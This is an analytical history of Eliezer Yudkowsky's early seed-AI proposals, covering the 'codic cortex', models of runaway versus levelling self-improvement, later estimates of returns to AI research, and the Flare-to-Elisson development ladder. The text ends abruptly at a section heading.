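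In a May 2000 message, *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) described how an AI's sense for code would work. A human who reads a tic-tac-toe program, he explained, goes through it line by line and builds up an argument that the whole thing plays the game. Except in very short programs, the reader soon loses track of the code itself and reasons from a memory of what each piece is supposed to do. If that memory is wrong, the program has a bug that the reader can't see. An AI with a codic cortex would perceive all of the code at once, together with its larger structures, as far as its working memory allowed.

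A typical feature would be an instruction that follows a pointer, a stored memory address, without first checking that the address exists. The codic cortex would detect this as directly as the eye detects an edge. He suggested that one way to build such a sense was to run each line on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, which would give a statistical picture of what the line did. The codic cortex might also detect qualities such as elegance, but it would not have elegance as a goal. It was meant to perceive code, and the program would learn to write code later, after forming concepts about what it perceived.

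Yudkowsky did not count a compiler as a codic cortex, although it might do some of the same things. He ruled out spreadsheets and the chess computer Deep Blue too. Deep Blue evaluated each position separately and did not detect patterns that recurred across its search. He also argued that a sense can do nothing without a larger mind to use it, whereas Deep Blue could play chess unaided.

A codic cortex might make bugs obvious without helping much with the design of a better mind. Sighted people don't have to work out where the pixels go, yet most of them paint badly, because composing a good picture takes more than seeing. *Singularity and the codic cortex*, a later post on the website of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, makes a similar objection. Much of low-level programming is bookkeeping, which computers do quickly. The hard part is inventing new concepts and representations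 and understanding whatever the program has to deal with, which the post argues takes the whole mind. It also points out that humans have already become much better programmers by learning new ideas and building better tools, without rearranging their brains.

This objection is especially serious for a program that starts below the human level. The Foresight post quotes Yudkowsky's claim that an AI with a sense for code might not need human-level general intelligence to program better than a human. That claim is false if good programming requires the whole mind.

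### Kasparov with a chess computer inside

The codic cortex was one example of what Yudkowsky called "the AI Advantage", the benefit of having deliberate thought and fast, simple computation in the same mind. He illustrated it with Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, and Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat him in 1997. Kasparov considered few positions and relied on concepts developed over many years, while Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of moves. Yudkowsky imagined combining them into a Kasparov who wonders how to get a queen to a certain square and pauses for a fraction of a second while his mind automatically searches a million moves. In a closer combination, the dozen positions he consciously considered would already be the most plausible ones five moves ahead.

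A programmer who could think about the purpose of a change while faster processes followed its effects through a large program would find debugging very easy. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI with every human ability would be "considerably on the other side of transhuman", not merely human-equivalent, because it would also have these fast processes.

But the combined player already has Kasparov's understanding of chess, whereas a seed AI would start with much less than a human understanding of programming. Yudkowsky allowed for this by suggesting that a program with only part of human thought might reach human-level ability if fast computation made up the difference. That is plausible in chess, since Deep Blue won without any concepts like Kasparov's. But a chess program can list every legal move and score the resulting positions almost instantly, while changes to a mind take much longer to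 evaluate. Lenat had met this difficulty in Eurisko, where testing a heuristic took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because a single trial might require the program to create and test a dozen concepts first.

### An illustration: from sorting to a new ability

As an invented example, suppose that a seed AI keeps a list of 1,000 tasks and often has to sort them by importance. Its programmers gave it a simple method that searches the whole list for the most important task, moves it to the front, and then repeats the process on the remaining tasks. Sorting the list this way takes 499,500 comparisons.

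The codic cortex represents the method as one loop inside another. It runs the code on lists of different lengths and notices that doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The program then connects this with the method's purpose, which is only to produce an ordered list, and understands that many comparisons are redundant because their results follow from earlier ones. Finally, it invents a replacement that splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way and merges the results. The new method needs fewer than 9,000 comparisons.

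This is a 55-fold improvement in sorting, but it does little for the program as a whole. If sorting took up a tenth of the running time, even an infinitely fast method would make the program only about 11% faster. The program would also be no better at finding the next improvement than an ordinary program on a slightly faster computer.

Next the program examines its record of how it found the replacement. It tried 4,000 changes before one worked, and 3,900 of them affected lines of code that hardly ever run. It therefore writes a heuristic that counts how often each line runs and starts with the busiest. If the next problem is similar, the program will need about 100 attempts instead of 4,000. It has now improved its ability to improve itself, roughly as Eurisko's heuristics worked on each other. The gain will last only as long as its problems come from busy lines.

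Later the program tries to run several of its parts at once on different processors. Its attempts keep failing because two parts sometimes change the same list at the same time and corrupt each other's results. The program can represent what each part does but not the order in which events happen in different parts, so it can't find a reliable solution by searching among its existing ideas. It needs a new module with data structures for the timing of events, codelets that detect conflicts, and connections to its knowledge of causes and code.

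Eurisko would have stopped there until Lenat typed in the new units. A seed AI was supposed to recognize what kind of idea it lacked and create one. Judging whether it had succeeded would also be harder. It could check a sorting routine by counting comparisons, and a search heuristic by averaging results over many problems, but the value of a whole new module might show only in much later work. By then the program might have changed in other ways that made a before-and-after comparison unreliable.

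### Gingell's objection

Matt Gingell, a member of the Extropians list, skimmed the design in 1999 and did not think it differed significantly from classical AI. He called it a traditional approach, with a number of modules, each containing knowledge of a particular domain, and a centralized world-model that connected them. He also criticized the plan for self-improvement, arguing that if you had written a program that could understand and improve itself in an open-ended way, you had already solved the interesting part of the problem.

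Yudkowsky replied on 2 September that the modules contained codelets rather than knowledge, and that their domains were things like causality or similarity, not facts about cars or the French Revolution. No part of the program would correspond to a central world-model, which was only a way of viewing the connected contents of all the modules together. Asked what was wrong with existing AI research, he said that researchers insisted on simplified models and on systems a small team could build in a year, and that they tackled one piece of a problem at a time. He wanted to build a complete cognitive architecture, and did not expect it to be small.

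The reply is convincing about the central world-model but less so about the modules. *The Plan to Singularity* proposed modules for causality, cash-flow analysis and natural language, which look rather like the specialized components Gingell had in mind. The remaining differences were the design's size and its supposed ability to extend itself.

Yudkowsky agreed with Gingell's other point. "Precisely," he wrote, and he restated the whole problem of seed AI as writing a program that can "represent, notice, understand and improve on" both its individual pieces of code and its overall design. He apparently took this as a sign that he was working on the right problem. But if that ability is the problem, a design that lists it as one of the parts still has to explain how the program gets it. Only a running program could have settled the matter, and he had not begun to write one. When O'Regan asked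 in June whether he had started building the AI, he answered that he was mostly concerned with getting enough hardware and finding volunteers who could write a new kind of software. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he wrote that even Chrystalyn was "simply an idea", and that he would probably need at least a month of thought to turn it into a design.

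## Why was self-improvement expected to run away rather than level off?

Yudkowsky had no program to run, so he had to argue in general terms about how one would progress. The critic he most wanted to answer was More, who expected human-level AI but doubted that it would jump straight to a drastically higher intelligence. More pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists had not managed to use it to raise anyone to a higher level. He also argued that a fast AI would still have to wait for experimental results, and that people can speed up research too, by dividing it among themselves. He thought enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

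Yudkowsky argued partly from the AI Advantage, which would already put a program with every human ability well above the human level. He added in *Singularity Analysis* that better thinking could outweigh a larger number of thinkers. In his example, six billion people who know a trillion words between them have no advantage over an AI that has heard only a hundred words but has formed the concept of a letter.

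These replies apply to a program that is already as capable as its programmers. A seed AI would start below that level, and its improvements might taper off before it got there. Yudkowsky therefore needed a model of how one improvement would lead to the next.

### Power, efficiency and intelligence

The model relates power, efficiency, and intelligence. Power is the computing power available to the program. Efficiency is how much intelligence the code produces from a given amount of power, so power and efficiency together determine intelligence. Intelligence also affects efficiency, because a more intelligent program can optimize its own code better. Yudkowsky called this last relation "non-obvious", but he assumed that more intelligence always meant more efficiency.

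Computing power changes little in the short term. Even a program running on the whole Internet would reach a maximum and then have to wait months for faster chips. Its power would rise sharply only once it was intelligent enough to advance the technology itself, for example by designing better circuits or helping to develop nanotechnology. Until then, any runaway improvement would have to come from efficiency.

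Yudkowsky named three points that a program might reach:

- At a bottleneck, the curve of efficiency against intelligence flattens out. Additional intelligence then yields almost no additional efficiency, and the process stops.
- At the Transcend Point, each gain in intelligence raises efficiency enough to produce an equal or larger gain, "or at any rate an increment that sustains the reaction".
- At the Singularity Point, each gain raises power as well as efficiency, because the program can now improve its hardware.

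He allowed that the process might eventually level off. After the Singularity Point, he wrote, it might continue forever, reach infinity in a finite time, or die out at some level unimaginably far above human intelligence. He and More disagreed about whether it would level off before it got that far.

### The gains as a series

Yudkowsky described the model in words and put no numbers into it, but a simple series shows what it implies. Let k be the size of each gain in intelligence divided by the size of the gain before it. (In the chip calculation, k stood for the growth in the amount of work.) If the first gain is g and k stays constant, the total is

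g + gk + gk² + gk³ + ... = g/(1 − k) when k is below 1.

When k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Starting from a first gain of 10 points, three values of k give these results:

| k | First five gains | Total after 10 gains | Total after 50 gains | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.3, 0.6 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10, 9, 8.1, 7.3, 6.6 | 65 | 99 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 10, 11, 12.1, 13.3, 14.6 | 159 | 11,639 | No limit |

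The second and third programs are hard to tell apart at first. After five gains, the second has improved by 41 points and the third by 61, though the second will never gain more than 100 and the third will keep improving without limit. Small errors in k also matter a great deal near the threshold. A k of 0.99 gives a final total of 1,000, ten times the total for 0.9.

In Yudkowsky's terms, k is the product of two slopes: the efficiency gained per point of intelligence and the intelligence gained per unit of efficiency. If a point of intelligence adds 0.2 units of efficiency, and each unit of efficiency adds 3 points of intelligence, then k is 0.6 and a first gain of 10 leads to a total of 25. The program levels off because each gain produces a smaller one, even though the slope of efficiency against intelligence never flattens. A self-improving program can therefore fail without meeting a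 bottleneck as Yudkowsky defined it.

There is no reason for k to stay constant. Hanson pointed out that in stories of runaway improvement, an engineer usually makes itself 1% smarter again and again, and the task never gets harder. If the engineer makes the easiest improvements first, the later ones will take more work. He compared this to schooling, where students do learn how to learn, but teachers cover the most valuable concepts first and the benefit of further years eventually declines. In the series, this would make k fall. If k is 1.1 for the first ten gains and 0.5 from then on, the total levels off at about 183 points.

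The value of k also depends on how one measures intelligence. Suppose a program's score doubles with every round of improvement, from 10 to 20, 40 and 80. The gains are 10, 20 and 40, so k is 2. On a logarithmic scale, the score rises by the same amount each round, so k is 1. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives chess as a real example. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the usual rating scale for players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both scales are valid, and switching between them does not affect whether growth has a limit, because if a number grows without limit, so does its logarithm. But on a test scored from 0 to 100%, every program's score eventually levels off.

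*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) instead defines recursive self-improvement in terms of work. A system shows "recursive gain" if the successor it helps build can make the next improvement of similar size with less work, or a bigger improvement with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue throughout a sequence of systems. This definition doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, but someone still has to judge which improvements are comparable.

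Finally, the series counts rounds of improvement but not how long they take. With k at 1.1, fifty rounds might take a week or a century. Forethought's 2026 paper calls the length of a round the "generation time" and shows that intelligence can reach infinity by some date only if the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough. If every round takes at least a day, intelligence will still be finite on any given date, however large the gain per round. The generation time did shrink quickly enough in Yudkowsky's chip argument, because each round took half as long as the last.

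Growth can be extremely fast without reaching infinity at a definite date. An example in the paper is a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Under many models, this would suggest that the measure was heading for infinity at a definite date. But if the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential and the measure would never reach infinity.

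### A stall before the human level

Yudkowsky predicted a bottleneck followed by "a sharp snap upwards", rather than steady growth. The bottleneck would come below the human level, while the program could tune its existing parts but did not understand how they fitted together. It would speed up those parts until the easy improvements ran out, and then get stuck, as Eurisko had. A program that understood its own architecture could write new abilities for itself and rebuild the old ones, and each change might make further improvements possible. Yudkowsky therefore thought that architecture was probably the Transcend Point. From there the program would pass the human level quickly and halt only when it was intelligent enough for "rapid infrastructure", meaning nanotechnology or something similar that could build new hardware fast.

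The series exposes a gap in this prediction. If k is well below 1 before the program understands its architecture, its gains die away before it reaches the point where k rises, unless it gets help. Yudkowsky suggested that a stuck program might get through by "brute time", making its searches ten times wider and deeper while running at a tenth of the speed. But he expected the cause of the bottleneck to lie deep in the architecture, in which case this might not be enough. Faster computers might help. Programmers could also keep improving the program by hand, as Lenat had with Eurisko, but then humans would be doing the hardest part of the work.

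Yudkowsky also called it just a guess that architecture would be the last obstacle, and attached "no great force" to the claim. A program that understood its architecture might stall again below the human level because it lacked computing power. He thought the amount of power might affect the outcome as much as all the complexities of the program's design, and that a particular amount could produce a bottleneck at almost any point. He could therefore describe one plausible path, but couldn't calculate where a particular program would stop.

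### Spare computing power

Yudkowsky thought that a badly written seed AI might improve more sharply than a good one. Nobody knew how the brain achieved its efficiency, so an imitation of it might waste nearly all its hardware. In his answer to More on the Extropians list, he imagined a crude, almost unconscious version that used a hundred times the power of a human brain. It might take up a tenth of the Internet as it would be twenty years later and still run at "glacial speeds".

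Suppose this program learns to write code as efficient as the brain's. It can then do everything it did before with 1% of its hardware and use the other 99% for additional intelligence. Yudkowsky argued that by the time it has used up that 99%, it will probably have found further efficiencies and learned how to build new hardware. As evidence that extra computation could make a program qualitatively better as well as faster, he cited Deep Thought, a chess computer that got its strength from searching enormous numbers of moves.

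The argument assumes that the program can find the hundredfold saving. Its programmers would have written the better code themselves if they had known how, so a program still less intelligent than they are has to discover something they could not. The argument also assumes that spare hardware turns into intelligence at a good rate. Under Vinge's logarithmic "Murphy's Counterpoint", a hundredfold increase in hardware would add less than seven times as much intelligence as a single doubling.

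A well-written seed AI would have less waste to eliminate, and so less to gain from rewriting itself. If human programmers turned out to be better designers than the process that wires the brain, their program might match a human with a tenth of a brain's computing power, and it might be unable to write more efficient code than its creators had. Yudkowsky conceded that such a program could stay at the human level for years, through two or three doublings of computing power. He was confident that it would eventually pass that level, and put the upper limit at ten years. If computing power doubles every two years, ten years allows five doublings, or 32 times as much power, but he did not explain why that would be enough if three doublings were not.

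This concession brought Yudkowsky closer to More's position than the rest of his argument suggests. More had allowed that large improvements might take years, and Yudkowsky now accepted that they might, though he thought it unlikely. He admits several times in his essay that More "could be right".

### Does the human level mark a barrier?

Yudkowsky considered how More might be right and found a better argument for a stall than More's own. He wrote that all humans, by and large, operate at about the same level of intelligence. This could be a coincidence, or it could mean that something stops every mind at that level. Anyone guessing where AIs would stop improving "could do worse than to guess 'the same place as all the other sentients'". This argument fit his own Algernon's Law, which holds that any simple way of making people much smarter must have an evolutionary disadvantage, since otherwise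 it would already have evolved.

Yudkowsky replied that humans have never gone through the self-improvement loop that a seed AI would. Genes specify the architecture of the brain, and a biological process that he called the "neural programmer" wires up the circuits. That process makes no use of the intelligence it produces, so a brilliant engineer can neither redesign her brain's wiring nor improve the process that wires it. If there was a bottleneck, it was in the neural programmer, which works at a level far below human thought. Yudkowsky would have been "amazed" if the neural programmer could invent architectures, so he saw its limits as another case of the bottleneck he already expected.

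The reply rebuts the argument he had raised. People have never been able to redesign their minds, so they can't show what happens to minds that do. They also have similar levels of intelligence because they belong to one species and inherit the same basic brain design, which makes six billion people closer to one observation than to six billion. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson similarly write in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that humans are presumably just the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and that there may be far more intelligent minds that evolution never produced.

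Yudkowsky also claimed that human intelligence was easy to increase by giving more neurons to a particular mental ability. He thought the neural programmer could make good use of at least twice the normal number, and that evolution had stopped adding neurons only because brain tissue uses so much energy. He based this claim, but not the rest of his reply, on "personally witnessed evidence", which he admitted would be difficult to prove formally without more experiments.

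But the reply only removes a reason to expect a barrier at the human level. It provides no evidence that a mind able to redesign itself would keep finding improvements. Yudkowsky asked himself whether he could reach superintelligence if he were suddenly able to reprogram his own neurons. He did not know, and thought he would probably cripple himself by accident first.

More's original argument also survives in part. Humans can't rewrite their own brains, but they can rewrite AI programs, and many people have worked on that for decades. An AI that had just reached human level would join that effort as a fast researcher with a good sense for code. How much it helped would depend on how quickly AI research was running out of easy improvements, which researchers have since tried to measure.

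### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Yudkowsky returned to the problem in the technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He identified the key quantity as the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability a mind gains by using what it already has to improve its hardware and algorithms. This quantity plays much the same role as k. He discussed evidence from human evolution, Moore's Law and chess programs, but he did not estimate a value. He proposed that each side next write down the curves it assumed, so that others could test them against history.

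Eth and Davidson did attempt an estimate, for AI systems that can do all the work of AI researchers and that run on a fixed amount of hardware, so in Yudkowsky's terms only efficiency can rise. Their key parameter, r, is the number of times AI software doubles in capability each time the total research work done so far doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of the software takes less time than the last, and if r is below 1, each takes longer.

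They illustrate this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, after which the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the times are 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. If this pattern continues, the total time never exceeds eight months, however many doublings follow, so in theory efficiency becomes infinite. The work gets harder in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

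The best evidence on r comes from image recognition, where the central estimate is 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates in other fields range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. After allowing for new capabilities as well as greater efficiency, Forethought's 2025 report gives a best guess of between 1 and 4. But researchers made this progress while their computing power was growing, which let them run more and larger experiments. To allow for fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson cut their best guess to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both running away and leveling off.

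When r is below 1, the software keeps doubling, but each doubling takes longer than the last. In the simple series, by contrast, a k below 1 puts a ceiling on the total. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. More would have been right that the slower case was not a runaway, but it would still be a very large change by his standards.

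A more recent estimate also uses data on how much AI has been helping researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labor or training computation. In their model it does so if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They put both growth rates at a tripling every year, which makes the return 1.
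- The second number is the proportional increase in research effort that comes from making AI one point more capable on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests.
- The third is the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. They estimate it at 6.5, which means that doubling the efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence for the second number, so they worked out how large it would need to be for the feedback to sustain acceleration by itself: 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. They compared this with a survey in which engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that its models made them four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so the increase works out at about 9% per point. The product of the three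 numbers is then about 0.56. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it appears to be getting stronger.

This conclusion depends heavily on rough inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true increase was only twofold, the gain per point falls to about 4%, much further below the threshold. But they also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year. Using that in their formula, with everything else unchanged, would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which the benefit was probably rising, so the latest models may add more per point.

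More accurate data would help, but even a precise measurement would apply only to the present level of AI. As Forethought's 2026 paper points out, whether growth tends toward infinity depends on its whole future course, so a weak stretch now could precede a strong one later. The reverse could also happen. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves some parts of its own development until the remaining parts hold it back. Suppose two processes each account for half the computing needed to build a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process comes to need no computing at all, overall efficiency only doubles.

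They expect the largest improvements where results take little effort to check, such as when a program makes an existing model run faster. They expect smaller improvements where checking takes a lot of effort, such as in designing new architectures, where Yudkowsky had predicted that a seed AI would get stuck.

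## Why did its proponents think a seed AI hard to build on purpose?

A seed AI could redesign its own architecture only if human programmers first gave it one good enough to start from. Building a seed was meant to spare them the work of building a finished mind, but in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky still called creating any mind "the hardest solvable intellectual task in existence" and thought it would take more genius than any single breakthrough in history. He recalled a remark by John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, that the field needed 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects. Yudkowsky hoped that one Drexler, which he aspired to be, and another 0.3 Manhattan Projects would now be enough.

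Dividing up the work resolves much of the contradiction. In February 2002 Yudkowsky guessed that general intelligence would take 80% of the effort of building a seed AI, self-improvement 10%, and making the program "Friendly", or safe for people, 10%. By this estimate, the programmers would not have to design the later, more intelligent versions, but they would still have to create most of a mind.

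Builders of a seed AI also can't use some of the shortcuts available in ordinary AI, such as giving a program knowledge that it has no way of learning, or subsystems that it can't understand or change. Yudkowsky wrote in the *Plan* that these shortcuts made other kinds of AI "considerably easier" than seed AI. That is hard to reconcile with a 10% share for self-improvement, unless most of the difference in difficulty came from aiming for less than general intelligence. He had five main arguments for expecting the work to be hard, some better than others.

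### No simple principle

Yudkowsky did not expect intelligence to come from "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", or from such principles and a lot of knowledge. He thought AI's founders had adopted theories like these because their projects were small and their computers were weaker than a modern pocket calculator, so they needed theories of the mind that promised success with those resources.

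In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) called AI researchers' habit of looking for one simple explanation of intelligence "physics envy". Physicists win Nobel Prizes for finding a simple layer beneath many complicated phenomena. AI researchers already know their bottom layer, ones and zeros, but this helps them no more than atomic theory helps someone build a bicycle. He complained that one project after another had tested a single idea as the key to intelligence and then discarded it. Hardly anyone reused Eurisko's self-modifying heuristics. Even Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, apparently left them out of Cyc, his later project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand.

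Lenat's Cyc was the obvious attempt to achieve AI with a lot of knowledge. On the Extropians list in 1998, Yudkowsky agreed that common-sense knowledge might be important, but denied that a semantic net, a diagram of concepts joined by labeled links, could represent it. He wrote that Lenat had "produced a big win using a big insight" and then failed with many smaller ones. If the big win was Eurisko, this remark is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's argument, because he was attributing the best existing seed AI to one idea.

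For positive evidence, he quoted the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who held that evolution has no tendency to build organisms on simple and general principles. But if so, evolution would have produced a complicated brain whether or not a simple design was possible, so the brain's complexity is weak evidence of what programmers must write. The failures of past projects are ambiguous too. Weak computers may have led researchers to choose simple theories, but they could also have caused those theories to fail, even if one of them was right.

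### Parts that depend on one another

Yudkowsky thought of intelligence as a "supersystem" of parts that do specialized jobs for each other. He compared them to the heart, which supplies oxygen to the other organs and doesn't chase prey itself. Without a heart, a person is not a slightly worse hunter but dead. In *Levels of Organization* he divided the system into five levels:

- Code is the program text and its data structures, which take the place of neurons.
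- Sensory modalities perceive one kind of thing each, as the visual cortex does with scenes. The codic cortex belongs here.
- Concepts are ideas that the mind abstracts from what it perceives, such as "three".
- Thoughts combine concepts to describe or change an imagined situation, rather as a sentence does.
- Deliberation is a sequence of thoughts that explains, predicts or plans something.

In *Milestones for GISAI* (short for *General Intelligence and Seed AI*), Yudkowsky (2001) set out the order in which programmers might get these levels working. First, each part had to work in isolation. Then all the parts together had to produce one "choreographed" thought, which used general machinery but had every step planned in advance.

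Next the programmers would write a concept such as "three billiard balls" by hand, and work up to "three sets of four billiard balls" and "number". To test whether the program could form concepts itself, they would delete "three" and put the program in a simulated world where that concept was obvious and useful. Meanwhile its thoughts would progress from fixed templates with a few blanks to free combinations, and it would begin to link thoughts into sequences. He guessed that a program partway through this process could learn tic-tac-toe. The list left out memory, the senses and, as he put it, "whole bunches of stuff".

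Progress on one part could be hard to see. Suppose a task needs all five levels, and each works half the time, independently of the others. The program succeeds in about 3% of its attempts. Perfecting one level raises this to 6%, which its developers might not notice. If the other four levels already worked 95% of the time, the same improvement would raise success from 41% to 81%.

The argument applies to general intelligence more than to useful software. Yudkowsky counted Marr's work on vision as a success, along with Copycat, Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell's program for solving analogy puzzles, though each captured only one facet of the mind. He also thought that human designers had an advantage over evolution because they can add several parts at once that work only in combination, while evolution can add a part only if it is useful immediately. He therefore expected the first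 successful system to be "a complete but imbecilic mind", with every necessary part present in a primitive form.

### Programming without a sense for code

Human programmers would have to write all this without the codic cortex they hoped to give the program. Yudkowsky noted in the *Plan* that large software projects already tended to bog down beyond a certain complexity. Eugene Leitl made the point more strongly in February 2002 on SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky ran. He argued that one person can build a system of only limited complexity, that a team's limit is not much higher, and that a large group's may be lower. He predicted that engineers who tried to code an AI explicitly would fall short.

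Samantha Atkins replied to his message that a good architect can divide a system into parts that each stay below the limit, as long as the interactions between them do too. She answered "So we do a seed" to the prediction about explicit coding.

The argument depends on her condition about interactions. Five parts can interact in 10 pairs, and fifty parts in 1,225. In well-designed software, most of those pairs never affect each other. But Yudkowsky thought the parts of a mind depend heavily on one another, and the more they do, the less it would help to divide the work. Starting with a seed makes each part smaller but doesn't remove any of the levels.

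The lack of a sense for code is a weaker reason for pessimism by itself. People have written operating systems with tens of millions of lines without such a sense, though slowly and with many bugs. The lack matters more when a program's parts are interdependent, because programmers can't easily trace a fault through them.

### A program that can read itself

Ordinary software has to make sense only to its programmers, who often leave the reasons for a design unrecorded. A seed AI would need those reasons in a form it could use. Suppose a programmer limits a list to 500 items because the computer has little memory. A program that can read only the number 500 cannot determine whether it can safely raise the limit on a computer with more memory, or whether another part of the code depends on the limit staying at 500.

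Writing the reason down helps only if the program already has usable concepts of memory, lists and purposes. The program therefore needs some understanding before it can make much use of an explanation meant to support that understanding. Yudkowsky wanted Elisson, his planned seed AI, to have an explanation of everything, but he did not work out how much of it a very unintelligent first version could use.

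He did propose a tool to help with access to the code, a programming language called Flare in which programs and data would share one format. LISP already stored both as lists, and Flare would store both as trees in XML, a text format for labeled data. *Goals of Flare*, a statement of the project's aims, distinguishes reflection, in which a program inspects its own objects and data, from self-modification, which extends this to its code.

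A shared format makes code easier to find and change but doesn't show what the code is for. Lenat had already learned from Eurisko that small changes to heuristics written in plain LISP usually produced useless rules. Requiring intelligible code therefore made a seed AI harder to build, and Flare solved only the more mechanical part of that problem.

### An unknown amount of computing power

The 1998 guesses at how much computing power a crude seed AI would need differed by a factor of a thousand. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, or twenty years if computing power doubles every two years. At the low end, Yudkowsky thought such a program might run on the Internet of the day, or on a single supercomputer twenty years later.

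This uncertainty would also make experiments hard to interpret, because if a program stalled, its designers might not know whether its architecture was wrong or their computer was too small. The *Plan* says that if the best hardware available proved inadequate, the team should keep researching and try again when a significantly better supercomputer appeared, but to follow that advice they would have to know that hardware was the problem.

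Yudkowsky also considered using brute force to make up for a poor design. If nanotechnology produced vastly faster computers before anyone had a seed AI, a relatively stupid program might improve itself by searching much more widely. He believed that Deep Blue had examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two, and so could be called a billionth as smart, though its actual speed was about 200 million positions a second. However, changes to a mind are much harder to score than chess moves. Yudkowsky left open whether "human smartness can be brute-forced", but he thought human evolutionary history made it worth trying.

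### The ladder from Flare to Elisson

If a mind was too complex for any one project to build, an industry might still build most of the parts it needed, one at a time. Yudkowsky devised a sequence of technologies by starting with the finished seed AI and working backward. He dated his belief that he could map the whole path to the early morning of 28 April 1999. He intended the early steps to be useful to ordinary programmers, so that companies would have a reason to pay for later ones.

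| Stage | What it would add |
|---|---|
| Flare Zero and Flare One | A language with one format for code and data. The second version would also let a program examine its own running state. |
| Aicore One, or Chrystalyn | Some general reasoning, which programmers could apply to a new field by writing a module for it. |
| Flare Two | Aicore as part of the language, giving programs a little common sense. |
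| Aicore Two and the Planetary AI Pool | A better Aicore, and a worldwide exchange of modules and heuristics between AI programs. |
| Self-optimizing compiler | Translation in both directions between machine code and readable source code, including the AI's own. |
| Aicore Three | Modules that learn how to connect with each other, and an AI that can improve parts of its own code. |
| Elisson | A complete seed AI. |
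| Transcendence | Elisson's rise past the human level, on adequate hardware. |

The Planetary AI Pool shows the appeal and limits of this approach. A word processor might learn to offer the date whenever someone made regular entries in a document, and other people's word processors could copy the feature. Yudkowsky worried that the Pool would find all the easy improvements in its first two days and nothing interesting afterward. Even if it kept finding improvements, it would use enormous computing power to tweak bits of code, with no more intelligence than the best local program could achieve.

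Yudkowsky had similar doubts about the whole Aicore series. By Aicore Three, the AI would be able to read all its own code and would have the world's best modules and heuristics. He still considered this necessary but not sufficient, because runaway self-improvement would also need "a fundamental spark of creativity". He planned to pursue that in a separate, probably centralized research project that would begin as AI went mainstream and use the industry's tools and experienced programmers.

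So the *Plan* favors incremental work on almost everything around the central problem, but denies that such work would solve it. This division is reasonable to a point, since better compilers and debuggers would make any large program easier to write. But the "spark" is only a name for whatever would still be missing, so the ladder can't be used to measure how close anyone is to it.

### Three stages and a private team

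Yudkowsky soon abandoned most of this sequence. In a note he added to the *Plan* after the Singularity Institute was founded, he wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that the Institute did not currently intend to develop the program as open source. Instead, a private team would design a seed AI in three stages. He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, which might allow the Institute to build one with fewer resources, though he had no working program to support this lower estimate. He kept the ladder as a fallback.

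In his 2001 milestones he described three stages like this:

1. The program approaches general intelligence, while heuristics modify each other unintelligently in the background, as in Eurisko.
2. It uses its intelligence to understand and modify its own design, and rewrites itself from Flare into machine code.
3. Teaching, more hardware or both bring its skills, especially in design, up to the human level and on to the Singularity.

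Yudkowsky expected the third stage to go fastest, because by then people would be teaching the program more than writing it. He thought a "hard takeoff", his term for self-improvement that carries a program well past the human level with little further help, would most likely begin before the program matched humans overall, and he did not rule out an earlier start. He believed he knew how to build enough for a takeoff, but did not know which parts were necessary.

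That admission weakens the argument from interdependence. If an AI's advantages could make up for a missing part, a mind without that part need not fail as a body without a heart does.

The Institute also grew more suspicious of intermediate products, which the *Plan* had relied on to pay for each new step. In a January 2002 message, a writer speaking for the Institute warned that a useful early application would have to be less than a general intelligence. A team would spend much of its effort making that application work, and only some of the results would help with the larger goal.

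Flare continued for a while as a tool. KurzweilAI's *XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched* (2001) reported that the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin would lead the project. Yudkowsky said the language would let an AI "introspect and tinker with its own source code", but less than two weeks after that report he stressed that Flare would not determine the AI's design. The Institute officially canceled the project in 2003, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

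### Goertzel and three kinds of self-modification

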